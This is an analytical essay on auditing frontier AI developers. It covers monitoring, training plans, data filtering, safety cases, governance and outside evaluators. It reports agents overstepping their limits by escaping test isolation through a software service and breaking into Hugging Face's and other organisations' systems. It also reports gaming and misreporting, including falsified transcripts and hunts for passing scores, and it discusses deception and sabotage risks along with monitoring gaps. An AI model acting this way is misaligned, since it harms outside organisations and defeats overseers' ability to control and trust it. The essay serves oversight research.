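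To audit monitoring, an auditor can compare a list of the places where a model runs with tools against a list of those the monitoring covers. The auditor can also trigger a harmless alert to see whether it reaches a person. The same drill tests incident response, including who has the authority to stop a run and how long they take to do it. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could test this rule outside working hours, such as at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

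### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident began in tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no approved internet access and were meant to work separately. But they could use an internal service for installing software, which had a limited internet connection. Agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet, first in training and later in the tests. The dates below come from the company's technical report.

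| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed unauthorised access and messages around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service broke down, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took it offline and blocked known routes; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
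| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | None until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. They mainly studied the week of 7 July and did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of the earlier warnings comes only from the company. OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on, but it may have described its response favourably.

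Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet during tests that involved an outside firm's environment, then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left internet access on. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, not to a deliberate attempt by the models to escape.

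The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided a third case in August. Ten of 122 runs (about 8 per cent) included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. If the testers had meant the runs to be offline, the agents had affordances they shouldn't have had, and a security audit should cover the fault. If the testers had allowed some internet use and the agents went beyond it, the problem was in permissions and propensities, which call for a deployment audit and a system evaluation.

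| Case | What people assumed | What differed | Audit that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, access | Agents could not reach the internet or one another | Affordances, because of weak security | Security audit |
| OpenAI, behaviour | Agents would stay within the assigned task | Propensities | System evaluation |
| OpenAI, oversight | Isolation made the usual safeguards and monitoring unnecessary | Guardrails, which were a deliberate choice | Deployment audit of internal use |
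| Anthropic | The test environment was offline | Affordances | Security audit |
| AI Security Institute | Agents would take only approved actions online, or none | Affordances, or permissions and propensities | Depends on what the testers had allowed |

The division between deliberate and unintended access works well for Anthropic's incidents but less well for OpenAI's. OpenAI deliberately gave its agents the software service, and many of them shared the same login, but it did not intend the service to connect them to one another or to the internet. A deployment auditor might have approved the service because the agents needed software, while a security auditor might have approved the network because the agents had no direct connection. Someone has to examine what a deliberately granted tool could lead to, as Stix and colleagues' instruction to consider every action that an affordance could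 enable requires. A deployment auditor should pass the answers on to the security auditor.

### Affordances and the line between training and deployment

The 2026 cases largely support Sharkey and colleagues' view that risk depends more directly on affordances than on whether a system is in training or in use. Agents at OpenAI reached the internet during training in May, and the model mainly responsible for the July attack was never meant for release. Anyone who assumed that systems are safe before deployment would have recognised the danger only after these systems had entered other organisations' computers.

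The stage of development still affected the outcome because people based decisions on it. OpenAI did not apply its customer safeguards to these internal tests, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning had focused on staff who used models for coding and did not cover these tests. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the stage affected the risk through the guardrails. An auditor can therefore treat the label "internal test" as a reason to look for missing safeguards.

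Access alone doesn't explain the attack either. Some agents that found the message board recognised what the others were doing and refused to join in. OpenAI found in early experiments that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and system prompt that customers get. The software may change what an agent can reach, while the prompt changes what it tends to do. The comparison changed both at once, so it can't show how much of the drop came from each.

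Impossible tasks contributed too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. A review limited to tools and connections would have missed this pressure. The developer could have reduced it by giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible.

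### Whether an audit would have caught the faults

An auditor should have been able to find Anthropic's configuration error easily by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment before the first run. Searching the records afterwards was much harder. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). If each of the three incidents occupied a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic and its testing partner should also have specified in their agreement who was responsible for checking the connection.

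An audit at OpenAI would probably not have found every flaw that the agents used, since some were previously unknown. The company had already tested and approved the environment. But even without knowing about a particular flaw, an auditor could have seen from the design that many agents shared a login to a service with its own internet connection, and asked what would happen if the service failed to contain the agents.

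Comparing the list of tests with the list of monitored activities would have made the gap in monitoring easier to find. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. An auditor should therefore check that some monitoring uses records the agents cannot alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

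The best opportunity to intervene came between 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and 7 July, when the tests resumed. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warnings and failed to act on them. The leaders handling the July problem did not realise that agents were communicating or why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May. A reviewer with access to both teams' records could have connected them and asked for proof that the new restrictions worked before the tests resumed.

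Sharkey and colleagues say every proposed change in affordances should be audited. That rule might not have triggered such a review, because OpenAI had just reduced the agents' access. A better rule would also require a security audit after any system gains access it was not meant to have, before work resumes. An outside evaluator with a few days of black-box access could not have done that audit, because the evidence was in network logs, staff messages and the agents' written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked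 results. Security auditors could use such records to choose which failures to simulate next.

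## Reviewing training plans, data and compute

A training design audit reviews the data, compute and procedure a developer intends to use, ideally before the run starts. The auditor can then check whether the run follows the plan. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet during training. A deployment audit before release, or an evaluation of the finished model, would have come too late to stop them.

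### What the auditor examines

Sharkey and colleagues count the hardware, the phases of training and the planned evaluations as part of the design, along with data, algorithms and affordances. The table gives examples of what an auditor could check.

| Part of the plan | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, filters, and samples of what the filters kept and removed | Data added since approval |
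| Algorithm | Which behaviour earns a reward, and whether cheating could earn it too | Signs of cheating in high-scoring attempts |
| Compute | Planned total, and the largest similar system already tested | Compute used so far |
| Affordances | Networks, tools and people the system can reach | New connections and attempts to get round limits |
| Evaluations | Which tests, at which points, and who runs them | Whether the tests took place and what they found |
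| Stopping | Which results stop the run, and who may restart it | Whether the run stopped when it should have |

Rewards matter most in reinforcement learning (RL), where a system attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Sharkey and colleagues suggest scrutinizing RL more closely because it may produce systems that behave dangerously.

Companies often promise in general terms to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient, and that schedule evaluations during training and before and after release. The auditor should check that the plan for a particular training run states a specific condition for pausing, such as "pause if the model completes three of these 20 hacking tasks", so that staff don't have to argue under pressure about whether results are "concerning".

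For systems with large amounts of compute or extensive affordances, Sharkey and colleagues want developers to register training runs and get approval before starting them. The developer, auditors and regulators would each assess the risks, and a publicly accountable institution would make the final decision. Developers would also publish, or at least show auditors, their alignment strategy, which is their overall plan for making successive systems behave as intended. An auditor who sees only one run can't judge that plan.

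They also recommend assessing a slightly smaller system before approving a larger one. Their example of a dangerous design is a run that makes a system 1,000 times larger before anyone understands similar smaller systems. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. A thousandfold jump is about ten doublings, so it would skip nine sets of tests. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

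The amount of scrutiny should depend on the expected gain in capability, so even a short phase of fine-tuning could deserve a full audit. But someone has to estimate that gain before training starts, which is difficult.

### Compute as a trigger for audits

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's algorithms relative to a reference method. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its algorithms are three times as efficient as the reference method, effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

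Effective compute should track capability better than raw compute, but Sharkey and colleagues consider it too hard to measure for use in regulation. Algorithmic progress has no agreed measure, and a method may be three times as efficient for programming but no more efficient for translation. They expect regulators to rely on correlates such as raw compute, which a developer can estimate before a training run and an auditor can compare with hardware records.

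The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings extra duties for the provider. This presumption would apply to a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the reference efficiency but not to one trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at three times that efficiency, even though the second model's effective compute is twice as high.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. GPT-5 may still have exceeded the EU's threshold, but a model trained with more compute isn't always more capable.

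OpenAI has since proposed basing capability limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity would reflect a better algorithm, unlike raw compute. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

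A compute threshold is still useful for making sure nobody trains a very large system without an audit, but it shouldn't be the only trigger. New affordances, a new training method or fine-tuning on a dangerous skill can each justify auditing a run far below the threshold.

### Whether filtering data removes an ability

Auditing training data is more worthwhile if removing text about a topic reliably prevents a model from learning about it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some were meant to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

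The filter had two stages. First, a program searched documents for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 91 per cent of documents in the main training set passed this stage without further review. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. Running it took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

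The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8 per cent of the main set. A weaker version used the classifier only for the final phase of training, which reduced the share of documents removed there from about 9 per cent to 5 per cent.

A model could get 46 per cent of the answers right on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four options, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated knowledge.

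The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best of those safeguards.

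The filtered models performed well, however, when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects kept the models from performing well, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

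These results are good evidence that filtering makes a specific body of knowledge harder to restore. They are weaker evidence about the most capable models, which are much larger and may infer missing facts from related facts. The test also measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out laboratory work. Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and a well-funded attacker could run one for much longer.

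### Auditing training data and retrieval databases

Several leading developers have said they filter training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was or how they evaluated the result. An auditor should ask for all four.

Reading a random sample of the remaining data would reveal little. If 5,000 dangerous documents remain among 500 million, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. The auditor could instead add known dangerous documents to a copy of the data and count how many the filter removes. These should include documents in several languages and some that avoid the usual technical terms, because a keyword list may miss them.

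The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also describes training data as difficult to search systematically at scale. Data audits can still uncover problems besides dangerous knowledge. The report notes that the *New York Times* relied heavily on a data audit in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

When an auditor should review training data depends on how the system learns. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a developer needs to filter a fixed dataset only once, before training, but must continually check data that a system collects as it learns. If a developer retrains a system periodically, the auditor should review the data before each round.

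Even a perfect audit of the training data does not cover what the system can look up later. If a university connects a filtered model to its archive of virology papers, the model may regain much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a task that requires combining many papers.

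A filtered model therefore still needs a new evaluation when its retrieval database changes. Sharkey and colleagues apply this rule whether software copies the retrieved passages into the prompt or the model has learned to use the database through its internal layers. It makes more sense to repeat every test when a company adds a new kind of content, such as security manuals or virology papers, than when it adds a supplier's contract. If a system searches the live web, the auditor can't review all the content in advance and has to rely more on restricting and recording what the system retrieves.

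Keeping sensitive knowledge in a database can also make it easier to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without that knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it. The auditor would then need to check who has access and whether other users can connect a database of their own. Restricting access this way does not work for a model whose weights the developer has published.

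### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the history of safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing an AI system as well as deploying it.

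OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected properties emerge at each new level of capability.

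The documentation would cover how training discourages harmful behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the system. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, a member of another team would write a dissent looking for weaknesses and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. The company would also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone found a flaw that might invalidate the argument.

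An auditor could directly verify compliance with some of the guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers should also store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only RL training, so a model with an approved safety case would still need a deployment audit before staff used it with tools.

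The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the proposal but doubted that following all of it would be a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. One concern was that the proposal relies on listing risks, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of. The writer also argued that an attempt at misconduct should count as an incident even if a barrier stops it. This change would be easy to make and would give auditors evidence about a system's propensities before any harm occurred.

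By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also said that responsible frontier training should have no live internet access.

Outsiders can now check parts of the argument. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, and METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developer. For this it will get selected versions of models from different points in training, relevant training data and records of interventions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

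An auditor who sees only selected material may not know what is missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

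Under these terms, outsiders can test particular claims but can't establish that the safety case is complete. OpenAI's own leaders hold the vetoes, whereas Sharkey and colleagues wanted a publicly accountable institution to decide.

### Trade secrets, delay and weak predictions

A training plan contains information that competitors would value, such as the mix of data and the algorithms. Companies fear that evaluators could take it to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But the review it describes is evidence that close inspection is possible. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises. The researchers still found several new vulnerabilities.

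The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood published only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They also had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Apollo's later agreement is better in one respect, because it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to limit what auditors publish, but a weaker one for restricting their access.

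Delay is a real drawback of these audits. OpenAI paused RL training on the latest models it intended to deploy for two weeks in 2026, and Help Net Security reports that the company's stricter security requirements caused significant costs and further delays. Monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the compute needed for the activity it covered. A company that accepts such burdens alone may fall behind less careful rivals. OpenAI argues that common standards would remove this disadvantage, which is also a reason to make the audits compulsory. Auditors can reduce the delay by reviewing a plan while the smaller runs are under way, and by asking for much less when a developer makes a minor change to a model with few affordances.

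The most serious objection is that a training plan is a poor guide to what a system will be able to do. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack good models for predicting when a capability will emerge. Propensities can be surprising too. According to thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authority, and OpenAI cancelled its release after internal tests. Approval of one training run is therefore weak evidence that a similar one will be safe.

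Much of a training design audit does not depend on predicting how capable the system will become. An auditor can establish whether the system has a route to the internet, whether monitoring covers the run and whether someone has authority to stop it. For the parts that do depend on prediction, a regulator could approve a run only up to the first checkpoint, where capability tests would determine whether it continued. The staff responsible for meeting the deadline should not be able to waive those tests.

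## Reviewing how the developer is run

A rule that stops training after a failed test works only if someone enforces it. Suppose the developer of the model behind the payments agent finds, a week before release, that the model obeys hidden text in 3 per cent of forged invoices. The engineers want another month to reduce that rate, but the head of sales has already promised the model to a bank. Whether the developer delays the release depends on who decides, what test results they have seen and whether an engineer can object without risking their job.

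Governance helps determine an AI system's effects because people decide, throughout a model's life, how to train it, when to release it and how much to spend on protecting it. Weak governance can cause several problems at once. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents and blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development above safety. Testing OpenAI's models could not confirm or refute that allegation. An auditor would have to find out what managers knew and why they made their choices.

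### Three tasks and their evidence

Mökander and colleagues give governance auditors three tasks: reviewing the company's structures, creating an audit trail of the model's development, and mapping who is responsible for what. The table shows how each might apply to the early release.

| Task | Evidence | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Review the structures | Safety policy, committee minutes, bonus schemes, interviews | The safety committee can delay a release, but its members lose their bonuses if they do |
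| Create an audit trail | Dated decisions, test results, records of data and model versions | The committee approved an older version, before anyone had found the 3 per cent failure rate |
| Map responsibilities | Job descriptions, on-call rotas, incident files, interviews | Two teams each expected the other to warn the bank |

An auditor should compare these kinds of evidence, because each has gaps. Minutes may record that a committee "considered" a test result when its members saw it on one slide for a minute. Interviewees forget things and may protect themselves or their colleagues. Incident files are often more useful because they record what staff did under pressure. A chart of responsibilities at OpenAI, for example, would not have shown that the leaders handling the problem in early July did not know what another team had noticed in May.

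The auditor can also count how often decisions went each way. If safety staff asked for a delay 12 times in two years and got one once, the 11 refusals may all have been reasonable, but the records of those refusals are the first to read.

### Judging the whole company from one part

Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a company can cause harm with a model it never releases. Suppose one auditor finds that a developer's public model refuses to help with hacking, another that its main data centre is secure, and a third that a committee reviews every public release. They could all be right while researchers run a version of the model without safeguards on poorly monitored computers elsewhere. The committee wouldn't review that version because nobody plans to release it. Concluding from the three audits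 that the company is safe would be an abstraction error.

Brundage and colleagues want a company's audits, taken together, to cover all three components, though they don't expect every audit to examine everything. That seems right, but someone has to keep track of what each auditor left out.

A similar argument applies to regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that special rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, identified by criteria such as annual spending on AI research. One reason it gives is that compute thresholds can miss capable models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in a California bill vetoed in 2024.

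Training compute is also hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed part of a training run. A company could favour whichever answer kept its model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as the theft of secret algorithms or an employee sabotaging safety systems, don't depend on a particular model's properties.

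Supporters of rules for models argue that such rules leave customers free to use AI as they like, while supporters of rules for uses want developers to be free to experiment. Another objection is that a spending threshold would miss a small company that fine-tuned a published model for a dangerous purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and uses still have a role, and they exclude narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. Their proposal is therefore a good way to decide whose governance to audit, but it offers little guidance on auditing a hiring firm or a benefits department.

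### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as the models hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how outsiders checked that conclusion.

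From 20 August, a small METR team could read the unredacted draft and discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also provided a draft review by its stress-testing team, samples from its tests of the models' propensities, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds.

METR then listed the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. For example, METR wanted to know whether training had hidden any relevant abilities, and whether it had penalised the model for writing down deceptive reasoning. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew better a chance to object. METR followed up on five subjects:

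| Subject | Anthropic's response | What remained unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the monitoring | Shared evidence | METR did not run its own test of the monitors |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model | Shared evidence | METR did not publish it, so readers cannot assess it |
| Growth in effective compute between models | Shared estimates and some of the method | METR could not directly verify the estimates |
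| Training pressure on the model's written reasoning | First called it negligible, then found that it might not have been | How far the pressure had taught the model to hide its reasoning |
| Whistleblowing about the report or its evidence | Had received no reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy | METR had only the company's statement |

The fourth answer best shows why reviewers should ask follow-up questions. Anthropic's initial version was probably wrong, and the company discovered this only when METR asked for details. It then revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but a reviewer who had accepted the completed questionnaire without asking further would probably have relied on a mistake.

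METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review had raised six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version had three and nine, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. The three significant disagreements were:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might conceal a bad motive simply by never writing it down.
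- The model might have recognised Anthropic's tests without any visible reasoning.
- For some routes, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the sabotage. Corrupting training data might be fairly easy if the company took few precautions.

METR did not think these points changed the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities. That reasoning would be much weaker for a more capable model.

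Staff interviews were the least thorough part of the review. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review. That person's account did not differ substantially from the company's answers. If one employee in ten knew of a problem, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. METR would have needed 22 such interviews for a 90 per cent chance of speaking to someone who knew, and probably more with volunteers, who may differ from their colleagues.

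Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information before publication, but made no changes. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report and considered the redactions justified. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team largely agreed with its reviewers, though it didn't endorse every concern.

### Later reviews and a survey of 16 employees

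METR raised more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's next sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that the model might have recognised the tests of its propensities and that Anthropic had little evidence to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

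The main evidence for that upper limit was a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined more closely in another review. Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people's answers suggested that it could or probably could. When Anthropic contacted those five, four said it was unlikely, and the fifth never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

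A more basic flaw was that the questionnaire's lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 40 per cent would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 1 per cent. Contacting only the people with worrying answers could also have biased the results, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A reviewer limited to Anthropic's documents would probably have had to disagree with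 the conclusion.

These reviews tested arguments about risk, not whether the company complied with its safety policy. A compliance audit would be easier in some respects, since an auditor can compare the date of a required test with the date of a release. But passing it would show only that the company had followed rules it wrote itself and could change.

METR has since assessed risks from developers' internal use of AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier work.

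### Who pays and who controls publication

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports at all. It didn't, and it let METR announce that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked.

The need for access can put the same pressure on evaluators as money. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they are careful because they want companies to let them back in. A nonprofit that accepts no fee could still lose access to a developer by annoying it.

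Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic nonetheless pays Accenture directly. Accenture is a large consulting firm with many other clients, so this is less worrying than it would be with a small evaluator that had two or three. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all such relationships and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer.

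Disclosure should cover more than fees. OpenAI chose Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, as an assessor, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence that it values its independence. Still, an assessor has a reason to please a company that might make another offer.

### What became of the September pledges

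In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The companies have since made quite different arrangements.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the two companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during negotiations. OpenAI announced its four agreements a month later. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and press accounts.

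| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Internal systems, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Four agreed questions about whether models undermine human control |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
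| Information off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR, like Apollo, can comment publicly on redactions. This helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't restore the missing evidence.

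Anthropic has come much closer to its pledge, although only METR has the full access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs permission to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator.

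OpenAI's assessors can examine important questions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. But thezvi concludes that these arrangements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and their terms support that view.

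The limits on conversations matter most for a governance audit. If an employee without approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion, Boise State Public Radio reports. An employee could hardly use that route to report a manager privately. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects readers from rumours, but it also makes it hard to publish accounts of pressure or poor decisions, which often leave no written record.

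### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company used a pretext to punish them for speaking out or working with outside researchers. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

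OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors.

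The public evidence is not enough to determine which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee may see a conversation with an evaluator as ordinary safety work while the company sees it as a leak. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The November agreement shows that this did not happen, but it doesn't explain why the company dismissed him.

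A governance auditor would want to read the policy and the investigation file, then find out how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar information with outsiders. The auditor would also need to interview remaining staff, since the three researchers warned that their dismissal was discouraging colleagues from speaking openly. The four assessments OpenAI has announced cover models, safeguards and monitoring, so they are unlikely to answer these questions.

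### Whether competing auditors would be strict enough

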